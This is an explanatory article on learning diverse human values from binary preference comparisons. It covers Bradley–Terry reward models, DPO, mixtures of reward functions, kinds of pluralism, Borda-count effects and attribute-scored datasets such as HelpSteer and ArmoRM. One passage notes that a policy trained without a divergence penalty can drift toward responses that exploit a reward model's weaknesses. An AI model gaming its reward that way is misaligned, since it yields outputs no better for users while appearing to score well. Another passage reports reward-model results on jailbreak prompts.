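# Learning diverse human values from binary preference comparisons

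## Preference data, reward models and pluralistic alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. The judgments are usually binary comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives any response to a prompt a score, with higher scores meaning more preferred. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats RLHF as one part of a longer process. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions, preference tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics improves performance on those tasks.

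People disagree about which response is better, but the usual procedure produces one reward function for everyone. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with differing values. One approach is to ask annotators for more detail, such as separate ratings of correctness and verbosity. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) object in *MiCRo* that such labels are costly and tie the data to a few predefined attributes. Large collections of binary comparisons already exist, and the question is whether an algorithm can recover the differing values of many groups from those alone.

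### From one comparison to a policy

In a preference comparison, an annotator is shown a prompt and two candidate responses. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's response was that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, with a note that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

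The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, longer and more cautious, and an annotator who preferred it for any one of these reasons would have left the same record. Some interfaces also collect the strength of the preference. Lambert describes early projects in which annotators used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for ties. The developers then converted these ratings to binary labels before training. Meta used preference strength when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing the gains shrink.

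The standard pattern comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors each ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the team split every ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the authors call quite high. Still, these screened and trained contractors differed on more than a quarter of judgments, and we cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether they were careless or held different values.

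To turn such records into a reward function, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward function and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a has a reward 2 higher than b, the probability that someone prefers a is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities, as Liu and colleagues point out. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to other rewards. The formula also doesn't distinguish between different sources of the same probability: 0.88 could describe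 one person who chooses a 88% of the time, or a crowd in which 88 out of 100 people firmly prefer a.

A reward model is a trained reward function. To build one, developers replace a language model's final layer with a small one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. For each comparison they compute the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. If the reward model initially gives the two answers about South Africa the same number, the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training that opens a gap of 2 in favor of GPT-4's answer lowers the loss to 0.13, while a gap of 2 in the wrong direction would raise it to 2.13. One comparison has very little effect, but InstructGPT's reward data covered about 33,000 prompts, and the trained model can score responses that nobody has compared. In a test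 by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The first figure is almost exactly the rate at which the contractors agreed among themselves.

The last step changes the language model itself. Researchers call it a policy here, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training raises the policy's average reward while subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same language model before this step:

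maximize: average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference model).

The penalty is there because a reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy can drift toward responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses and are no better for anyone. A parameter, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for a given β multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 2, the one with the higher reward becomes about 7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 0.5.

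*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that inverts this relation to express a response's reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from another's, so developers can substitute the policy's probabilities for the rewards and train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and implicitly fits a single reward function.

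Either way, the policy reflects the people who made the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to broader human values.

### Mixtures of reward functions

If one reward function cannot hold everybody's preferences, the obvious move is to fit several. A mixture is a set of reward functions r₁, r₂ and so on, called components, each with a weight wₖ, where the weights are never negative and sum to one. It predicts a choice by averaging the components' predictions:

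P(a preferred to b) = Σₖ wₖ σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b)).

Suppose a user asks how to sleep better, and the candidates are a two-line answer and a long structured plan. In a mixture of two reward functions, one has weight 0.7 and gives the short answer a reward 2 higher, while the other has weight 0.3 and gives the plan a reward 2 higher. The mixture predicts that a person prefers the short answer with probability 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.65. A single reward function with a difference of 0.63 also predicts 0.65. Choices on this pair alone can't distinguish the two models, so any evidence for the mixture has to come from the pattern of choices across many pairs.

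Shen and colleagues use a mixture model whose weights depend on the prompt, so a component can have a large weight on medical questions and a small one on poems. They describe each component as a latent subpopulation with its own reward function. But the researchers choose the number of components before training, so that number does not show how many groups the population contains.

### Three kinds of pluralism

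How a developer should use several reward functions depends on what pluralism means. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the definitions that most later work uses. A question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how these definitions differ: should the city expand car-free streets?

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, the model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping current access. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that deciding this badly leads to false balance.

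Steerable pluralism means that the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If it is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it might support the expansion only with exemptions for disabled drivers, and it would argue from that priority throughout. The answer must follow from the stated perspective, so a change in the answer is not enough to show that the model is steerable. Developers must also choose which perspectives to permit, and a perspective as broad as a nationality makes stereotyped answers more likely.

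Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, then the model should give those answers in those proportions when asked many separate times. This is useful to a researcher piloting a survey but poorly suited to customer support. It also requires someone to choose the population, and the right choice is not obvious for a general-purpose chatbot. The model would also often express harmful opinions that are common in that population.

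There is some evidence that ordinary alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers, before and after this training, with those of survey respondents. They measured the distance between the two distributions of answers, where zero means the distributions are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of the two Llama 2 models they tested, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The study also does not separate preference training from other fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the change came from preference comparisons.

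Researchers disagree about how to classify personalization. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism because it steers the model toward one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately, arguing that predicting what one user likes does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. The separation seems worth keeping, because a system could please each current user and still have no component for people who never took part in the data collection.

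A mixture could in principle serve any of the three kinds. Developers could train a policy on each component, then show every policy's answer, pick one policy for the user, or draw one at random according to the mixture weights. These uses all assume that the components are correct, which a good fit to the overall numbers does not guarantee. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

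### Components, subgroups and who made which comparison

The swapped groups show why subgroups should be distinguished from components. A subgroup is a set of real people with similar preferences, while a component is one of the reward functions an algorithm has fitted. A component may match a subgroup, blend several, or capture a habit that most people show on only some prompts. To find out which, researchers need evidence about people, and getting it depends heavily on how the data are recorded.

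Linked comparisons show which choices came from the same person, who can be identified by a random number instead of a name. Anonymous comparisons don't include this link. Suppose two more prompts are added to the earlier question about sleep, and 65% of people choose the shorter answer on each of the three. With linked data, a researcher can check whether the same people chose the shorter answer every time, which would suggest that a subgroup prefers brevity. Anonymous data give only three separate figures of 65%, which would look the same if everyone were merely inclined toward short answers.

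Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit several reward functions without using annotator identifiers to link comparisons. They argue that grouping annotators by their recorded choices assumes that each group has stable preferences across contexts, whereas people's preferences shift with context, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They do not try to reconstruct hidden groups. They require only that, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that favor one response equal the share of annotators who favor it. Many different mixtures can meet that condition, and they accept any of them. This may be enough to show a range of views, but it does not support the claim that a particular component represents a particular set of people.

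### Three questions that come apart

Whether binary comparisons can convey the values of many groups therefore involves three separate questions, and a method can succeed on one and fail on the others.

**Can an algorithm recover subgroups?** This requires comparisons with enough information to single out the preferences of real groups of people, and a fitting procedure that finds those preferences. The answer depends heavily on whether the comparisons are linked.

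Even a perfect set of components is of little use to a new user until the system has weights for that user. Those weights might come from a few of the user's own comparisons, a written description of what they want, or the prompt itself. The original comparisons contain none of this information.

A component could match a real subgroup exactly and still capture only its patience with long answers, rather than its values. Whether components reflect values depends largely on what the annotators thought they were doing. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, annotators who provide evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, and annotators who have authority to decide on the public's behalf. If contractors were following a company's guidelines, two components may reflect two readings of those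 guidelines. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding any settled opinion, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

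## What a single reward function does with disagreement

A single reward function can exactly reproduce any split in preferences between two responses, as in the earlier example about sleep. Disagreement can make the fit inexact only when a third response links the comparisons.

### Log-odds that do not add up

The log-odds of a choice with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. For any three responses, then,

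log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Suppose two subgroups of equal size judge three responses, A, B and C. The first subgroup gives them rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0 and 2. The pooled choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, even though each subgroup's choices do.

| Choice | First subgroup | Second subgroup | Pooled | Best single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
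| A over B | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.643 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.551 | 0.598 |

The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for A over B and 0 for B over C. A single model fitted to those two pairs has to predict log-odds of 0.80 for A over C, a probability of 0.690, but the true probability is 0.551. When fitted to all three pairs at once, the best single model is wrong by nearly five percentage points on each.

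*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses a similar example to prove that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models have no single-model equivalent. A proposition in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that one reward function can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.80 + 0 − 0.20 = 0.60, so no single reward function can reproduce these probabilities.

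With the numbers above, this test would need about 140 comparisons of each pair before the loop sum reached twice its standard error. Real preference data cover only a sparse set of comparisons, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If people have compared most pairs only once or twice, the misfit is still present but hard to detect.

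### The fitted reward as a Borda count

Developers fit the single model whether or not the log-odds add up. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any reward to any response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores a response by its average chance of beating the other responses in the pool.

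The proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, a tiny change to one response's reward makes no difference to the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for each response a,

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for a, and it rises with r(a). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. They stress that the setting is idealized, since a real reward model is trained on few comparisons and uses the same parameters for every prompt. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses in the same order.

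In the example above, the Borda counts of A, B and C are 0.62, 0.40 and 0.47. The single model therefore ranks C above B, although people split evenly between those two and the average reward across the subgroups is 1 for both. C ranks higher only because it is preferred to A more often than B is.

A more serious problem is that Borda counts mostly don't reflect how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant with mostly high-income users, most of whom would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which harms the students who need the money far more than it benefits the majority.

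Shirali and colleagues give a similar numerical example. Ninety percent of people give one response a reward of 0.5 and another a reward of 1. The other 10% also give the first response 0.5, but they find the second offensive and give it −10. The first response has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with −0.1. Yet 56% of the pooled choices go to the second, because however much people hate a response, they can reject it at most 100% of the time. With only two responses, a single reward function fits the data perfectly, so a developer would get no warning.

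Compromise responses tend to do well under this rule. In another of their examples, three subgroups of equal size compare short, medium and long summaries. The first strongly favors long summaries, with rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long. The second strongly favors short ones, with rewards of 4, 1 and 0. The third mildly prefers medium ones, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, even though their average reward is 1 and short and long summaries each average 1.33.

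Medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. It would win two thirds if people always chose the summary they rated higher, so the margin depends heavily on how noisy the choices are. Later training can also magnify a small lead. The fitted reward gap is about 0.013, which hardly matters when β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 1. When β is 0.01, the same gap multiplies the odds of a medium summary over either alternative by about 3.6. The log-odds happen to add up exactly in this case too, so a single reward function fits the comparisons perfectly even though the three subgroups have different tastes.

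Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over strong support, which lets a compromise win, and note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward instead. Comparisons determine each subgroup's rewards only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the subgroups' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those arbitrary constants. This rules out, for example, ranking each response by the reward of the subgroup that likes it least.

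But the average reward can be a poor measure of how much people care, because a large reward difference in a Bradley–Terry model means only that someone chooses very consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who wanted to use the average reward would need other data, since it can't in general be determined from anonymous comparisons.

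Average reward and Borda count rank responses the same way when disagreement is spread evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single fitted reward function orders responses by average reward if people's rewards vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to the next. The two rankings diverge when some responses are much more divisive than others. In one simulation, everyone agreed on the value of each option below a cutoff, while each option above it was worth either double its usual value or nothing, with equal chance. Average value kept rising past the cutoff, but the fitted reward followed the Borda count, which falls by about half there.

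### Dependence on which responses people compare

A Borda count is an average over a pool of alternatives, so the ranking of two responses can depend on what else is in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options, in which people always choose the one worth more to them. Option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Option b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But b beats c 90% of the time, which is enough for a single fitted reward function to rank b first. Without c, a would rank first. This also gives annotators a reason to misreport, because someone who favors option a could help it by voting for c over b, even if they preferred b.

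With language models, the pool depends partly on which responses happen to be sampled. A model may produce ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-duplicates can change the rewards of other responses, even though they add almost no information about what people want. If everyone shared one Bradley–Terry reward function, the pool would not affect the ranking of responses, because a response with a higher reward would have a higher Borda count in any pool.

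Shirali and colleagues used real opinion data to test how often the pool of sampled answers could change a ranking. The data covered 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They grouped respondents by party leaning, inferred each group's rewards from how often its members picked each answer, and computed Borda counts from those rewards. They then searched for the smallest change from equal sampling of the answers that would alter the ranking.

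Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of them it altered the top answer. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Equal sampling put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each party group. The average reward put "not at all likely" first.

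The survey respondents never compared answers in pairs, so the test relies on choices that the researchers reconstructed from a model. They counted a question toward the 20% if any change in sampling, however large, could alter its ranking, as long as every answer stayed in the pool. Ordinary variation in a dataset would probably change fewer rankings. On most questions the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking, perhaps because the party groups often answered alike.

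Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a single model to these labels produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the three-option case, option a would now come first, but the labels would no longer show that 40% of people preferred both alternatives to it.

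### How much predictive accuracy is lost

Shen and colleagues try to quantify the cost of a single reward function with a theorem. It states that when the population consists of K subgroups, any single Bradley–Terry model has a loss of at least

2ρK × (average over prompts of the variance of m₁, …, m_K) + H.

Here ρ is a lower limit on every subgroup's share of the choices on any prompt. H is the loss a predictor would still have if it knew each chooser's subgroup and that subgroup's exact choice probabilities. The quantity m_k is the probability that subgroup k prefers the first response in a pair to the second, averaged over the pairs that the language model generates. Shen and colleagues conclude that the more the subgroups differ, the larger the unavoidable error.

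The averaging in m_k undermines this bound. In the paper's setup, the same language model generates both responses independently, so the pair (a, b) is as likely as the pair (b, a). A subgroup that prefers a to b with probability 0.9 prefers b to a with probability 0.1, and the two orders average to 0.5. The same holds for every pair and every subgroup, so every m_k is 0.5 and the variance is zero. The theorem then establishes only that the loss is at least H, which is true of any predictor and would be true even if everyone agreed.

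The problem is that one step of the proof in the appendix averages over response pairs before measuring how far apart the subgroups are. Calling the two responses "winner" and "loser", as the paper's notation does, doesn't fix this, because the proof treats the outcome of each comparison as undecided. The variance could be positive if the order of the pair carried information, for instance if the first response always came from one model and the second from another.

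Leaving out that step repairs the theorem. The resulting bound uses the variance of the subgroups' probabilities on each pair, which is then averaged over pairs, so it is positive whenever the subgroups differ on some pairs. For B against C in the earlier table, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and the loss must exceed H by at least 0.29 under the repaired bound. The actual excess is 0.33.

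The repaired bound applies to any predictor that doesn't know the chooser's subgroup, not just to single reward functions, because its proof never uses the rule that log-odds must add. The true mixture is one such predictor, and it also has to predict 0.5 for B against C. If all three pairs in the table are equally common, the loss is 0.297 above H for the best single reward function and 0.293 above H for the true mixture. So less than 2% of the single reward function's excess loss comes from using one reward function for everyone, and the rest comes from not knowing the chooser's subgroup.

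The split will differ in real data, but the example shows that a mixture can describe a divided population correctly and still barely improve predictions of anonymous choices. The large gains require some information about who is choosing.

### What a poor fit is evidence of

If log-odds fail to add up by more than sampling noise can explain, the choices did not come from one Bradley–Terry model. Subgroups with different values could be the reason, but so could a wrong assumption about noise. Suppose everyone gives responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the noise in their judgments follows a bell curve instead of the logistic distribution that the model assumes. They might then choose A over B 84.1% of the time, B over C 84.1% of the time, and A over C 97.7% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two figures would predict 96.6% for the third.

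Uneven attention can do more damage. Xing considers people who share the same rewards but notice some differences less easily than others. A fluent answer with a subtle error may split the votes evenly because few readers catch the error, even though all of them would mind it. In one example, the true rewards of A, B and C are again 2, 1 and 0, and people notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the others. They choose A over B and A over C about 60% of the time, and B over C about 88% of the time. The majority is right on every pair, but the log-odds of A over C don't equal the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C, and the single fit ranks B above A.

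Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two language models. The log-odds contained loops larger than sampling noise would produce, so no single reward function can represent the votes fully. Xing presents these loops as what we would expect from limited attention. Voters with different tastes would also produce loops, so the loops alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

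Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. They hid which kind each comparison was and fitted a model that gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version of the model, the response explained 89% of the variation in reward when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the two combined. The method had detected, from binary comparisons alone, that the data lacked a relevant factor. The researchers knew that this factor was the instructions given to annotators, but two subgroups of annotators with different priorities could have lowered the figure in the same way.

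This hidden disagreement can matter for safety. The same team tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. The researchers then scored each response by the low end of its reward distribution, which penalizes responses on which the two criteria conflict. Developers can do this without knowing what causes the disagreement. The better of the team's two versions cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

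*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that ratings by models, including reward models, match human ratings less well where annotators disagree. It suggests this happens because developers train these models mainly on examples with higher agreement. Such training is another possible cause of poor fit, and it doesn't require distinct subgroups of annotators.

A good fit also doesn't show that people agree. Suppose two equal-sized subgroups have opposite rewards, so that whatever one likes, the other dislikes to the same degree. The pooled choices are 50–50 on every pair, so all the log-odds are zero and a reward function that gives every response the same number fits perfectly. Anonymous comparisons would look the same if nobody had any preference.

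## What detailed annotation provides and what it costs

In fine-grained annotation, raters score each response on named attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, or state the criterion behind a choice. Developers can then weight the attributes differently for different users, instead of trying to infer from choices alone what the users disagree about.

### How raters score responses

Some datasets use a language model as the rater. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had models from a pool of 17 write four responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing about a million scores. The researchers gave GPT-4 a written standard for each score, put all four responses in one prompt and required a rationale.

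Three students compared 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, as a check on GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. The students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 68.6% of the time, so it predicted typical preferences at least as well as another student would have. But the students compared whole responses, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4's separate scores for honesty or truthfulness were right. A rater that tracks the majority also tends to miss dissenting views.

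NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use human raters. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people in the United States scored 37,120 responses, with one rater for each. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) recruited about 1,000 US raters and assigned at least three to every response. It kept the original five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. Its final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

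The table shows how well the HelpSteer2 raters agreed, as measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. A value of 0 means the raters agreed no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. The last column gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the final data.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
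|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The improvement comes partly from clearer guidelines and partly from the removal of disagreement. Up to five people rated each response, and the team kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. The annotation company, Scale AI, removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. The team then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The filtering makes sense for training one reward model, but it removes evidence needed to find subgroups.

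HelpSteer3, the 2025 successor, has no attribute scores. For one part, described in *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 people across at least 80 regions commented on responses or edited them to follow the comments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the other part, a set of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale of preference strength and gave a reason in one or two sentences.

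Agreement in the final comparisons was 0.89, but much of that agreement also came from filtering. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used much the same procedure in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and measured agreement of 0.49 before filtering and 0.88 after.

In the HelpSteer3 comparisons, Scale AI's raters handled the English prompts and mostly gave firm verdicts. Raters at a second company, Translated, handled other languages and more often said that one response was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier. An algorithm that fits components to these data could wrongly attribute differences in the companies' rating habits to differences in values between subgroups.

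### From scores to a reward

The simplest way to combine attribute scores is a weighted sum:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ.

Here rᵢ is a response's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight a user places on that attribute. A weight can be negative if the user dislikes the attribute. Suppose two users ask the same question and see a short response and a long one that is slightly more accurate. Both users give correctness a weight of 0.8, but the first gives verbosity a weight of 0.2 and the second gives it −0.4.

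| Response | Correctness | Verbosity | Reward for first user | Reward for second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Short | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The first user's reward is higher for the long response, which they would choose 80% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The second user's reward is higher for the short response, which they would choose 60% of the time. The long response scores 1 point higher on correctness and 3 points higher on verbosity, so a user prefers the short one when their weight on verbosity is below minus one third of their weight on correctness.

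Developers often haven't used this flexibility. To train language models on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues combined the detailed labels into a single reward function for everyone: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response counts as the right choice. Complexity and verbosity had no weight.

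*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also uses HelpSteer2, in a way closer to the two-user example. It treats different combinations of the dataset's attributes as targets and tests how well a model can steer toward each one.

### ArmoRM

ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, was among the most ambitious systems of this kind. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict 19 kinds of score, which they call objectives, using eight datasets. The datasets contained about 585,000 rated examples, many with several scores each. The largest dataset, UltraFeedback, supplied 240,000 examples rated by GPT-4, and HelpSteer supplied 35,000 rated by people.

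The team froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and added a layer that predicts the 19 scores. They rescaled all ratings to a 0-to-1 range. Each dataset covered only a few of the objectives, so they left missing scores out of the training loss.

Most of the predicted scores turned out to rise with length. To correct for this, the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

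r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity.

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses.

A small network then sets the weights. It takes the prompt x and produces 19 numbers g₁(x) to g₁₉(x), which are never negative and sum to one. The reward for a response y is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) r′ᵢ(x, y).

ArmoRM uses a network to weight each attribute according to the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and very little for an algebra problem. The network was trained on about a million binary comparisons. ArmoRM therefore needed binary data as well as ratings, because the ratings defined the attributes and the comparisons determined how much each one counted.

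ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Top scores had passed 95% by 2025, leading Wang and colleagues to call the benchmark no longer relevant. RewardBench also doesn't test pluralism, because each of its pairs has one right answer. In a test on named preferences, Shen and colleagues compared ArmoRM with MiCRo, their own system trained mainly on binary comparisons. They report that ArmoRM did better on one dataset and worse on another.

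ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt but not on the user, so two people who enter the same prompt get the same ranking of responses, however much they disagree. ArmoRM is therefore still a single reward function, with the problems described in the previous section. A developer could replace the automatic weights with a particular user's, but the training data don't show what any user's weights are.

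Researchers have used the 19 objectives to simulate people with different preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) creates artificial preferences by combining pairs of ArmoRM objectives, then tests the trained models on five objectives, three of which they didn't encounter in training. This makes disagreement easy to produce, but the simulated people can differ only in ways that the original datasets measured.

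### Criteria for a particular prompt

Annotators can record what makes one response better in a particular case, instead of scoring every response on the same list. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that most preferences depend on context that the prompt leaves out. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the best answer to an etiquette question on where the person lives.

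The RPR (reasonable preference reversal) dataset contains more than 20,000 entries, each with a prompt, a context and a preferred response. The entries come in pairs whose contexts reverse the preference, so a model that isn't given the context can do no better than chance. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favors verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other favors attention to the effect on the food industry.

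GPT-4 Turbo generated the RPR dataset through a series of prompts that Pitis and colleagues designed to produce labels people would agree with. They accepted that this would make the right choice rather easy once the context was known. RPR can therefore test whether a model follows a stated criterion, but it isn't evidence that any group of people holds that criterion. Shen and colleagues, who trained MiCRo partly on RPR, incorrectly describe its response pairs as human-labeled.

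The same team derives a bound that shows why labels for context might be worth paying for. Let Δ_z be the true difference in reward between two responses in context z, and let p_z be the probability of that context. Hats mark a model's estimates. The error in the estimated average difference is at most

Σ_z p_z |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p_z − p̂_z|.

The first sum is the error from misjudging the responses once the context is known, and the second is the error from misjudging how likely each context is.

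In the earlier sleep example, with its 70–30 split and reward gaps of 2, the average difference is 0.8 in favor of the short answer. A model with both rewards correct but an even split would estimate zero, and its error of 0.8 would come entirely from the second sum. More comparisons within each context wouldn't reduce this error, but a few labels showing which context applies would.

Labeled contexts also give a developer more choice about how to combine preferences. With a reward function for each context, a developer can use the average reward instead of the Borda count, or guarantee a minority some influence over the result.

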